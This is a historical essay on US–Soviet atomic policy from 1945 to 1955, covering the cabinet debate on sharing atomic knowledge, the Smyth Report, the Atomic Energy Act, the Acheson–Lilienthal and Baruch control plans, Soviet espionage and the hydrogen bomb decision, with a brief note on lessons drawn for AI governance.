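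Henry Stimson gave the forecast less weight than Groves or Bush had. He cared less about whether the Soviet Union would need four years or twenty to build a bomb than about whether it would be a willing partner once it had one. He admitted that an early approach gambled on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. But he thought it riskier to negotiate with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", which would deepen Soviet suspicion and spur a greater effort to build one. Robert Patterson, who succeeded him later that month, drew a firmer conclusion from the same range of estimates. In his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, he reasoned that if the monopoly would end within twenty years at most, preventing an arms race had to come first, even for the country with the head start.

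Stimson did not explain how anyone would check that the Soviet Union had stopped. In April he had called for unprecedented inspection, but in September he relied on the maxim that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". Trust might work in an assurance game, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it rewards whoever cheats. An offer might also have come too late to prevent a Soviet bomb programme, because Stalin had already ordered a full-scale one on 20 August.

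### The cabinet meeting of 21 September 1945

Truman asked his cabinet whether to share atomic knowledge on Stimson's last day in office. According to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson said that the country had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Dean Acheson, standing in for Byrnes, who was in London for a conference of foreign ministers, saw no alternative to Stimson's course.

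Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, objected that to be consistent the United States would have to share all its other weapons too, and might get nothing in return. He recalled how the country had scrapped warships after the First World War and then grown complacent until Japan attacked. The attorney general, Tom Clark, wanted to keep relying on military strength, and the agriculture secretary, Clinton Anderson, wanted to keep the secret. Truman pointed out that they were discussing an exchange of scientific knowledge, not industrial knowledge. Abe Fortas, representing the Interior Department, doubted that the two could be kept separate. He argued that the secret of the bomb would not last long once industry used atomic energy.

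Six speakers, including Acheson and Patterson, agreed with Stimson outright. A seventh, Julius Krug, agreed but wanted to wait six months before deciding, and two others supported Krug. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, promised a memorandum. This looks like more support than the Department of Energy suggests when it calls the cabinet unenthusiastic. But most of those who agreed did so in a few words, and the cabinet mostly argued about giving away information. Stimson's actual proposal, a three-way halt to bomb production, hardly appears in the notes.

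Newspapers described the meeting in the same terms. Papers Past's *Atomic Bomb Secret* cites a *New York Times* correspondent's report that the cabinet had discussed a proposal by Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, to reveal the secret to Russia. In polls that month, about 70 per cent of the public and more than 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Stimson, however, had not proposed giving the bomb to Stalin.

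Byrnes meanwhile tried his own approach in London, and it failed. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked him whether he had an "atomic bomb in his side pocket" and conceded nothing. Byrnes came home doubting that the bomb had any use in diplomacy, but he was no keener to negotiate about it. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) records that on 10 October he sided with Groves and wanted to secure "a decent peace" before any talks on the bomb. Forrestal asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper". When Oppenheimer told Byrnes that the government should already have approached Stalin, Byrnes replied that he admired Oppenheimer as a scientist but that Oppenheimer did not know the facts of foreign affairs.

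Truman took neither man's advice in full. He called for international arrangements to renounce the bomb, named Britain and Canada as the first partners for talks, and told reporters that the United States would not share its engineering methods. In November the three governments adopted Bush's plan for the United Nations to first open laboratories, then exchange industrial information under inspection, and finally eliminate the weapons. Byrnes liked the plan partly because it spared him from dealing directly with the Soviet Union. Stimson had warned against this approach, which led to the American proposals for international control in 1946.

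### What the Smyth Report revealed

While officials argued over what to tell Moscow, the government had already made a good deal of information about the bomb public. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released a long technical history by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist whom Groves had asked to write it in 1944. The history described the physics of the chain reaction, the methods used to enrich uranium, and how reactors in Washington State produced plutonium. Smyth left out the implosion design of the Nagasaki bomb and most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that a rival would need to run such plants.

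In September 1944, Bush and Conant urged Stimson to prepare a release of selected information. Once the bomb fell, reporters would ask how it worked and thousands of scientists would want to talk about it. Smyth also believed that citizens could not judge policy wisely on a subject they knew nothing about.

Groves also wanted the book to set a clear boundary, so that scientists could check what they were free to discuss. His foreword said that it contained everything the government could safely release, and that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Three days after publication, Truman ordered officials to release nothing further about the bomb's design, production or military use without his approval.

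The book showed other governments which methods had worked, which could save them from spending money on dead ends. The Soviet government printed 30,000 copies in Russian. The first American printing had mentioned that some fission products can slow or stop a reactor's chain reaction. The publisher's edition omitted this, but the Soviet translators had both versions and restored it. Like the wartime silence that Flerov had noticed, a deletion could show a careful reader what the Americans considered important. But the book probably helped the Soviet programme much less than its spies did, since they had already supplied a bomb design.

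### Secret from birth

Even the men who had run wartime secrecy worried about making it permanent. When the Interim Committee discussed a draft law on atomic energy on 19 July 1945, Bush thought its censorship was too broad and Conant feared for university research, according to Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945). The members generally agreed that the United States might lose its advantage if it restricted publication too tightly, because its own scientists needed to read one another's work.

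Scientists campaigned against the bill that reached Congress in autumn 1945, which they thought gave the army too much influence and threatened researchers with harsh penalties. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a rival bill with a civilian commission and more freedom for basic science. In February 1946, while Congress was considering it, news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic secrets. Congress rewrote the section on disseminating information as a section on controlling it, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

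The Act created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed, whoever produced it, whereas under ordinary rules a document becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Taken literally, the rule applied even to a physicist who worked out a design at home from published papers. Anyone who passed such information on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

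American courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows the government to ban the publication of atomic information. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

### Britain shut out

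The Act also prohibited exchanges with other nations, even about industrial uses, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. It made no exception for Britain, despite Britain's part in the wartime project. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. McMahon later told Churchill that if he had seen the agreement, he would not have proposed the Act in that form.

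Relations between the United States and Britain were already poor by then. In November 1945 Truman had signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, took this to include help with building plants. When he complained in April 1946, Truman replied that he would never have signed if he had understood the promise that way. Their exchange appears in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*.

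In January 1947 Attlee and a few ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. They did not want to depend on the United States, which had just shown that it could cut them off. Despite the Act, British scientists still had what they remembered from Los Alamos, including tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice and cannot get from documents. William Penney, who had worked on the bomb there, led the design. Britain still had to build its own reactors and plutonium works, and it tested its first bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952.

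The strongest argument for excluding Britain was the case of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos who had given the Soviet Union detailed plans of the Nagasaki bomb. Sharing a secret with an ally adds people who may betray it. But Fuchs had passed on his most damaging information before the Act became law. His arrest in February 1950 ended talks on a joint programme, in which Britain might have accepted some American-made bombs and left most of the production to the United States.

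Congress relented after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957 and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in the megaton range the following month. In the summer of 1958 it allowed the United States to share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own. Only Britain met that condition, and the two governments signed an agreement in July. Congress had meant to keep the bomb from spreading, but it was now rewarding an ally for having built one independently. Twelve years of withholding had forced Britain to duplicate a great deal of work and may have delayed its bomb, but did not prevent it. If the wartime partnership had continued, Britain might have settled for a share of the American stockpile.

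## The plans for international control of atomic energy, 1946

In December 1945 Stalin agreed that the United Nations should have a commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created one the next month. Byrnes, the secretary of state, needed a policy to present to the commission, and he wanted his department to write it before Congress could. He appointed a committee under Dean Acheson that included Bush, Conant and Groves. The committee passed the work to five consultants: Oppenheimer, three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies, and David Lilienthal, who ran the federal power company in the Tennessee Valley.

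*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, set out a single plan. The consultants had expected to list options without choosing among them, but after seven weeks they all agreed on one.

### Why inspection was not enough

Most people who had thought about controlling the bomb assumed that states would promise not to build one and that inspectors would check. The consultants began with the same idea but gave it up because, if states could own plants that supply both power stations and bombs, inspectors would have to work out what each owner intended.

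Inspection would also require many people. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Inspectors would also have to track where a country's scientists worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would want such dreary work, and expected privileged foreigners in factories to cause quarrels and accusations of bribery. An agency that only policed others would fall behind technically, and it could not look for a factory that worked on a principle it did not know about. A state that feared its neighbour was cheating would also have a strong reason to start a secret programme itself.

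### An authority that would own the mines and plants

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium. Reactors can turn thorium into bomb material, but only if they also have uranium. The Authority would run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. States, universities and companies could get licences for safer work, such as running small research reactors and making radioactive materials for medicine. The Authority's engineers would visit them to give technical help, and would see what they were doing during these visits.

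Under this plan, no state could legally open a uranium mine or build a plutonium reactor for any purpose. The mine itself would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove that its owner wanted a bomb. The consultants accepted that some state might still try to cheat, but thought all the work from mine to bomb was too large to hide. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court and ask for access.

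The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country in which they stood, so the consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would be warned at once and could take over the ones on theirs. In assurance game terms, this made it less dangerous to trust a partner who later broke the agreement. Los Alamos National Laboratory, in its account of the plan, notes that enforcement relied on transparency and cooperation more than on immediate punishment, so the plan depended on the United States and the Soviet Union working together. A seizure would have set off a race to build bombs. The plan protected against a surprise attack, but much less against a war long enough for both sides to arm.

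### Denatured fuel

The licences for power stations depended on an idea of Oppenheimer's called denaturing. The Authority would mix another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight, into the uranium-235 or plutonium it leased out. The mixture would still run a reactor but would not work in a bomb, and ordinary chemistry could not separate the isotopes. The consultants thought a state that seized the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to own nearly every large atomic power station. Even with denaturing, the Authority's own reactors would have produced about half of all atomic power, because they had to make the fuel for the other reactors.

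The consultants admitted that a state could remove the added isotope with a complex plant, though one smaller than the Manhattan Project's, and that future bomb designs might work with the isotope still present. Other scientists soon criticised denaturing. Groves called together leading scientists from the project to judge how much safety it offered, according to a State Department release of April 1946 that Atomic Archive reproduces under the title *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The *New York Times* headline on 10 April was "Denaturing Guard on Atom Not Sure".

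Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that denaturing is not technically possible. This is too strong for uranium, because uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 cannot explode, though a state with an enrichment plant can undo the dilution. Most power reactors now run on such a mixture. Plutonium is much harder to denature. Adding plutonium-240 makes a bomb more likely to go off too early and with less force, but in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. The consultants had therefore classed a kind of power station as fairly safe when it could have supplied a bomb programme.

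### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Truman soon regretted the choice. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he picked advisers who knew little about atomic matters. On 14 June 1946 he told the new commission that it had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

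Baruch kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any state that broke the rules. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment, which might include atomic attack. He also left the mining and refining of uranium to private industry. This weakened the clearest warning signal in the original design, because inspectors would again have to tell lawful mines from unlawful ones.

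Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, though it probably mattered little. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, all pointed this out. If a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, without a vote. But Baruch had stressed the veto so heavily to the American public that he had little room to give way.

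On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Breaking the ban would be a "crime against humanity", but each country would set the penalties in its own law. One committee would arrange exchanges of scientific information and another would see that states kept the agreement. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. Not wanting to reject the proposal openly so early, Baruch's team told reporters anonymously that the United States could not accept it.

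| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of dangerous plants | International authority | International authority, but private mining and refining | National governments |
| Response to a violation | Early warning, then other states act alone or together | Swift punishment, with no veto | National penalties, with the veto kept |
| American bombs | Handover at a late stage, with no date set | Handover at the end | Destruction within three months |

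Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt the Soviet Union expected the United States to accept its proposal. These historians think the Soviet Union wanted a propaganda success and perhaps some information about the American programme.

### Who would give up what first

When the talks began, only the United States had the bomb, and the aim was for no country to have it. Each step towards that would require one side to give up more than the other. The consultants wanted the Authority to begin with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium, because it could not control ore that it had not found. The United States would release its secrets in stages and hand over its plants, stockpiles and bombs later, on a timetable that governments would negotiate. Acheson's committee estimated that even the information needed for the talks might save a capable rival as much as a year of the five it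 would otherwise need to build a bomb. The committee left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the survey a central part of Baruch's plan and a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the plan with its own bombs intact. But the survey also came first in the earlier report, which assured Americans that they would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway. In July, Wallace made the Soviet case to Truman, arguing that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its ore, and that the United States wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans should be free to go on making bombs for most of the process.

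Each government was asking the other to give up its main protection first. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs long before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

The steps could have come in a fairer order. For example, the consultants' plan allowed the United States to stop making bombs on the day the survey began. But American politics made even small concessions difficult. In December 1945 the State Department had drafted a plan in which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. When Byrnes presented a proposal in Moscow that left out key passages on the stages, Truman was upset and Byrnes had to put them back.

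Even a fair timetable would have left another problem, which Zaidi and Dafoe take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. American officials wanted to know that the Soviet Union had no hidden plants, but a map of Soviet mines and plants would also have been a list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given American officials enough information without seeming to Soviet leaders like a threat to their state's existence.

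### Bikini and the December vote

Both countries kept working on bombs during the talks. On 1 July 1946 the United States dropped one on a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July it exploded another under water there. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the tests to competition between the American armed services for control of the new weapon. *Pravda* took them as evidence that the Americans were not serious about disarmament. The tests probably did little to change the outcome of the talks, since Gromyko had already rejected the main American terms.

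Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of the year the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. Molotov's friendly remarks on arriving in New York in October led the Americans to expect a mild speech, but he attacked both the plan and Baruch himself. On 30 December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

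The vote could not put the plan into effect. The plan went on to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it made little sense without Soviet participation anyway. Baruch resigned a few days later. The commission kept meeting until 1949, and the United Nations dissolved it in 1952.

### Why radical plans won support, and why they lost it

For a few months the United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, seriously considered handing them to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe found several reasons for this. The bomb had frightened both the public and officials, who expected any future major war to destroy whole cities. Many people also thought that ordinary diplomacy had failed, and governments were already creating new institutions such as the United Nations. The atomic scientists used their great prestige to campaign for international control.

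The American public's views were not entirely consistent. In September 1945 about 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have the bomb, although most opposed sharing its secret. In October 67 per cent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 per cent favoured control through the Security Council.

Many officials supported international control only weakly. Some backed it because it was popular or because they expected to blame Moscow if the talks failed. Others thought Baruch's terms gave away nothing important. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that such people may be essential to getting a radical policy adopted but quickly abandon it. In January 1946 Groves told Congress that without an enforceable ban on atomic weapons the United States must have "the best, the biggest and the most".

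Much of this support disappeared in early 1946. The Canadian spy case became public in February, and George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent a long telegram arguing that the Soviet Union was inherently expansionist. Disputes over Iran and Turkey made cooperation look even less likely. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was urging Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

Secrecy also made it harder for the government to judge what an agreement was worth. In January 1946 military planners assumed they could use 196 atomic bombs against 17 Soviet cities, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Because Groves controlled the information, Bush, Conant and Szilard could not openly challenge his twenty-year forecast, and officials who believed in a long monopoly had little reason to bargain it away. Meanwhile, the fight over the Atomic Energy Act took up much of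 the scientists' time and made international control a more partisan issue.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw lessons from this for other powerful technologies, including AI. They advise people who want international control to build coalitions with allies whose motives differ, and to expect some of them to change sides. They want technical experts to take part in policy early and to learn how politics works, and they warn leaders against relying on a small circle with access to secrets. The record only partly supports their trust in experts. Scientists forecast the Soviet bomb much better than Groves did, but a scientist also came up with denaturing. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest looking for officials close to retirement who might support idealistic policies, but they base this on only two people, Stimson and Byrnes.

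Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the period is a single case. They share the objections that Hatz records to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, and raise others. The public saw what the bomb did to two cities, while AI may offer no such demonstration before governments have to act. More nuclear weapons also add little to a state's power once it has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that could survive a first attack and retaliate. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would similarly stop being valuable.

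### Could a better plan have succeeded?

The failure to reach a deal may not have been Baruch's fault alone. He spent months arguing over the veto, and according to Zaidi and Dafoe, most historians think he did not try harder for a deal because he preferred none to one with more concessions. He expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. But the original Acheson-Lilienthal report would also have sent foreign surveyors into the Soviet Union while the Americans still had their bombs.

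Soviet sources suggest that Stalin would have refused any plan with serious inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb who has used Russian archives. Holloway quotes Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, as predicting in 1946 that any controlling organisation would in practice probably be American. He also quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko had an interest in making the two leaders look equally stubborn, and his memory may have been unreliable by then. But his account fits Stalin's decision to order a full-scale bomb programme ten months before Baruch spoke.

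Less secrecy in Washington might have changed the American position. If Truman had known in 1946 that the American monopoly would last only three more years, he would have had more reason to make concessions for an agreement. Stalin probably would not have changed his position, since he thought he could catch up and did not seem to fear an arms race. The United States would not accept a ban without inspection, and the Soviet Union would not accept the inspection a reliable ban needed. This looks more like what Oye calls Deadlock than a missed chance for mutual restraint.

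Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have secured international control, because there were so many separate obstacles. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union having roughly equal military strength, or far less conflict between the two countries in Europe and Asia. Their evidence on the Soviet side is weaker because they found less historical work to draw on, but based on what is known, they are probably right.

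The United States could still have made a better offer by stopping bomb production when the survey began. If the talks failed, it could have restarted its plants with a somewhat smaller stockpile. Stalin would probably have refused that too, but his refusal would have been better evidence of what he wanted than his refusal of Baruch's plan, because even a government that preferred mutual restraint had good reason to reject Baruch's terms.

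## The first Soviet bomb and the American decision on the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955

### A forecast five days before the test

On 24 August 1949, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) issued their latest forecast for a Soviet atomic bomb, putting the earliest possible date in mid-1950 and the most probable date in mid-1953. Soviet scientists exploded a bomb in Kazakhstan five days later. An American aircraft over the Pacific picked up radioactive dust from the test, and President Truman announced the news on 23 September.

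The CIA's first forecast of the Soviet bomb was more accurate than its last. Steury (2005) recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that in October 1946 the analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and that they moved closer to 1953 the more they studied the question. In their *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* of July 1948, they considered a bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". Soviet security had cut off almost all scientific news, so they based their timetable on the American project and adjusted it for what they believed about Soviet resources. They expected a shortage of uranium to slow the programme. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's rich ore, which was at least 50 per cent uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with 1 or 2 per cent.

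Some of the CIA's own evidence suggested that the Soviet programme was larger than its analysts believed. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American factories made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for that much was refining uranium, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts did not think the Soviet Union had enough ore for such a large programme. Instead of raising their estimate of the ore, they concluded that the programme was going badly.

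By July 1949 American officials knew more, but still expected no Soviet bomb for at least a year. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, wrote in a cover note to that month's estimate that the Soviet Union was certainly building a large heavy-water industry, and that if it used only heavy-water reactors, it could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. He had heard no rumours of Soviet graphite pure enough for a reactor, though he did not rule it out. The reactor that made the plutonium for the August test used graphite. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written that October, inferred from the explosion that at least one production reactor must have been running for about a year.

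Arneson's note also shows why the attempt to corner the world's uranium had failed. He estimated that the Soviet Union and its suppliers produced between 570 and 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, more than four fifths of it outside the Soviet Union, mostly in Saxony and Czechoslovakia. Groves had not allowed for the ore in countries that came under Soviet control.

### What the spies passed on

Fuchs and Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, both gave the Soviet Union details of the Nagasaki bomb. Neither knew the other was spying, so Soviet scientists could check one man's information against the other's. They could also skip methods that the Americans had tried and abandoned. For their first test they copied the American bomb, as Goncharov, who worked on later Soviet weapons, confirms in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. Soviet designers could already design a better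 bomb, and in 1951 they tested one that weighed half as much and exploded with twice the force. But Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the atomic project, preferred to start with a design that had worked.

The history site Weapons and Warfare estimates that Fuchs and Hall saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, which implies a saving of two or three years. Both figures are guesses. A bomb needs both a design and fissile material, so a stolen design saves time only if the design would otherwise have been finished after the material was ready. Weapons and Warfare also reports that trouble with the Soviet reactor delayed the test by eighteen months, so the designers were probably waiting for plutonium. Information about reactors, including what the Americans had published in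 the Smyth Report, may have saved more time than the bomb plans did.

The Americans tested a bomb less than three years after Groves took command, without knowing that one would work. The Soviet Union knew that it would work and had the plans, yet it needed four years from Stalin's order of August 1945, mostly because it had to find ore and build reactors and chemical plants. It was also poorer, and the war had wrecked much of its industry. If those estimates are right, perfect secrecy would have made the American monopoly last five to seven years instead of four.

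Fuchs also passed on American ideas about the hydrogen bomb, which helped the Soviet Union much less. In March 1948 he gave his contact in London papers on the "classical Super". In this design a fission bomb would ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and the mixture would ignite a long cylinder of liquid deuterium. The papers supported the first step with calculations but assumed that the reaction would spread down the cylinder. Soviet leaders treated the papers as evidence of a coming American advance and ordered their own research that June. Soviet physicists worked on a version of this design until the end of 1953, when they proved it could not work. The papers also described using radiation from the fission bomb to compress the starting mixture. This was close to the idea that later made hydrogen bombs possible, but the Soviet team thought the arrangement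 too complicated and did not analyse it.

Secrecy also hindered Soviet physicists. Fuchs's papers contained measurements of how readily deuterium and tritium fuse. In March 1949 the director of the weapons laboratory asked for permission to show them to Igor Tamm, who led a second group of theorists. Beria's officials refused, because this would let "extra" people see stolen documents, but agreed to send the numbers without saying where they came from. Tamm's group received them on 27 April, after the government had kept them from its own physicists for a year. An American journal dated twelve days earlier had printed similar figures. Vitaly Ginzburg, a member of Tamm's group, had proposed a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, while assuming that the reaction was many tens of times weaker than it is. The new figures made his fuel look far better.

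### The call for a "quantum jump"

Some Americans talked of attacking the Soviet Union before it had more bombs, but most officials looked for ways to stay ahead. The Los Alamos laboratory proposed a six-day week and faster work on better fission bombs. A few scientists and politicians wanted a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed their campaign in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

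Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, made the first recorded recommendation to pursue the hydrogen bomb. On 5 October he wrote to the other commissioners that the time had come for "a quantum jump" and proposed an effort as large, if necessary, as the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were soon lobbying for such an effort too, as was Senator McMahon.

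At Strauss's request, the commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. The committee, made up of eight scientists and an engineer, had shaped nearly every important decision about American fission weapons. The commissioners asked it whether the country would use a hydrogen bomb if it had one, and how valuable it would be compared with fission weapons. All the members except Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe, met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949.

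### The committee's advice to hold back

The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended not building the hydrogen bomb at all, but it wanted the United States to race in fission weapons. In the first part of its report, the committee asked for more fissile material, more bombs for battlefield use, and continued work on "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion fuel to make a fission explosion more efficient.

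The members warned that nobody could be sure a design would work without exploding it, and that this might take many tests. They still gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and the United States did so in three. They were less sure that the weapon would be worth having. Only the size of the aircraft or ship carrying it would limit its power, but for each dollar spent it might destroy no more area than ordinary atomic bombs.

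All eight hoped the world could avoid the weapon and thought an all-out effort to build it would be wrong at that time. They disagreed about whether the United States should give it up unconditionally.

James Conant wrote the majority's statement, and Oppenheimer and four others signed it. They objected that the hydrogen bomb could destroy such a large area that using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also thought owning it would damage America's standing abroad. They believed the Soviet Union might well fail to build one within ten years, and that an American programme would not deter it from trying. If the Soviet Union did use one, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They thought that by holding back, the country could set an example and put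 some limit on war.

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority statement, which used stronger language and called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they also made a more practical proposal. They wanted the President to say that the United States thought it wrong to start such a programme, and to invite other nations to join it in pledging not to build the weapon. They argued that the pledge would need no inspectors, because other countries would very probably detect any test, and that American atomic bombs would be enough to punish a state that broke it.

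Both groups thought fission bombs would protect the United States if it held back and the Soviet Union did not. This was the strongest part of their advice, because it did not depend on Soviet goodwill. A fission bomb could already destroy a city, so a Soviet government that feared a fission attack had little more to fear from a hydrogen bomb, even one a thousand times larger. The committee gave much less support for its hope that the Soviet Union would follow an American example of restraint. Bundy notes that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever produced solid reasons for it.

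### The replies and Truman's decision

Teller had answered arguments of this kind in October 1945, when he told Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, Americans could delay it by some years but not prevent it. He also thought that governments would reach a sounder agreement on control if they knew how dangerous the weapons could become. By 1949 advocates of the hydrogen bomb expected the Soviet Union to build one sooner or later. They argued that giving it up would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They saw no moral difference between developing this weapon and any other.

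Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, passed the commissioners' views to Truman on 9 November. Three of the five, including Lilienthal, opposed the hydrogen bomb programme. Two weeks later, Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued for it. He thought it unwise to renounce a weapon that an enemy could be expected to have, and he doubted that "a government of atheists" would refrain on moral grounds.

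The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted to be sure that no other country got ahead, though they did not ask for a crash programme. They told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Their chairman, General Omar Bradley, signed a memorandum arguing that a decision by the United States alone not to develop the weapon "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere" and that military needs decisively outweighed the moral objections. The chiefs were probably right that the Soviet Union would continue, but the committee had already allowed for that. Their real disagreement, as Jervis identified, was over how dangerous a Soviet lead would be.

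Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defence Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. Acheson could not see why Stalin would follow an American example of restraint. By 19 January Truman had told him that the chiefs' position "made good sense". On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended going ahead, in a meeting with Truman that lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he replied that in that case the country had no choice. He announced that the commission would "continue its work" on the hydrogen bomb, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

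The decision depended on very few people, and some of them lacked basic facts. George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had or how powerful they were, so he could not judge the committee's claim that these bombs were enough. The committee's members kept their advice secret and did not lobby for it, while Strauss, Teller and McMahon pressed their case in the Pentagon and the White House. Newspapers began to cover the subject properly only in mid-January, and Truman then hurried to decide before the public debate grew.

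Later advisers had reason to be careful about opposing new weapons. In 1954 a government board held hearings on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges. The board's chairman thought the charge irrelevant but insisted that advisers on such matters must sincerely want the strongest possible offensive weapons. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance.

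### How the Soviet government responded

Bundy wrote in 1982 that there was no evidence of Soviet hesitation, but records that became available later suggest there was a little. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, reports that Soviet leaders had ordered research in 1948 but postponed new decisions on the hydrogen bomb until the day of Truman's announcement. A special committee discussed it within four days. On 26 February the government ordered a bomb with the force of a million tons of TNT, to be ready in 1954.

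The timing suggests that Truman's announcement probably hastened the Soviet order, but not that the Soviet Union would have given up the hydrogen bomb if Truman had. Soviet physicists already had a plan of work for 1949 and 1950, and the weapons laboratory was recruiting more theorists in December. Beria may have put off the question while his laboratory was busy with the first atomic bomb. Still, the sequence counts against the idea that the United States was catching up with a Soviet crash programme, since the United States announced its own first.

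### The tests of 1952–1955

When Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, American scientists did not yet have a workable design. Early in 1951, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one, the two-stage bomb, while their colleagues were finishing calculations for a test called George.

Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist in Tamm's group, had thought of a simpler design in 1948, which his colleagues called the Layer Cake. It surrounded a fission bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Ordinary explosives compressed the whole device, which limited how powerful it could be.

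| Date | Test | Design | Force in tons of TNT |
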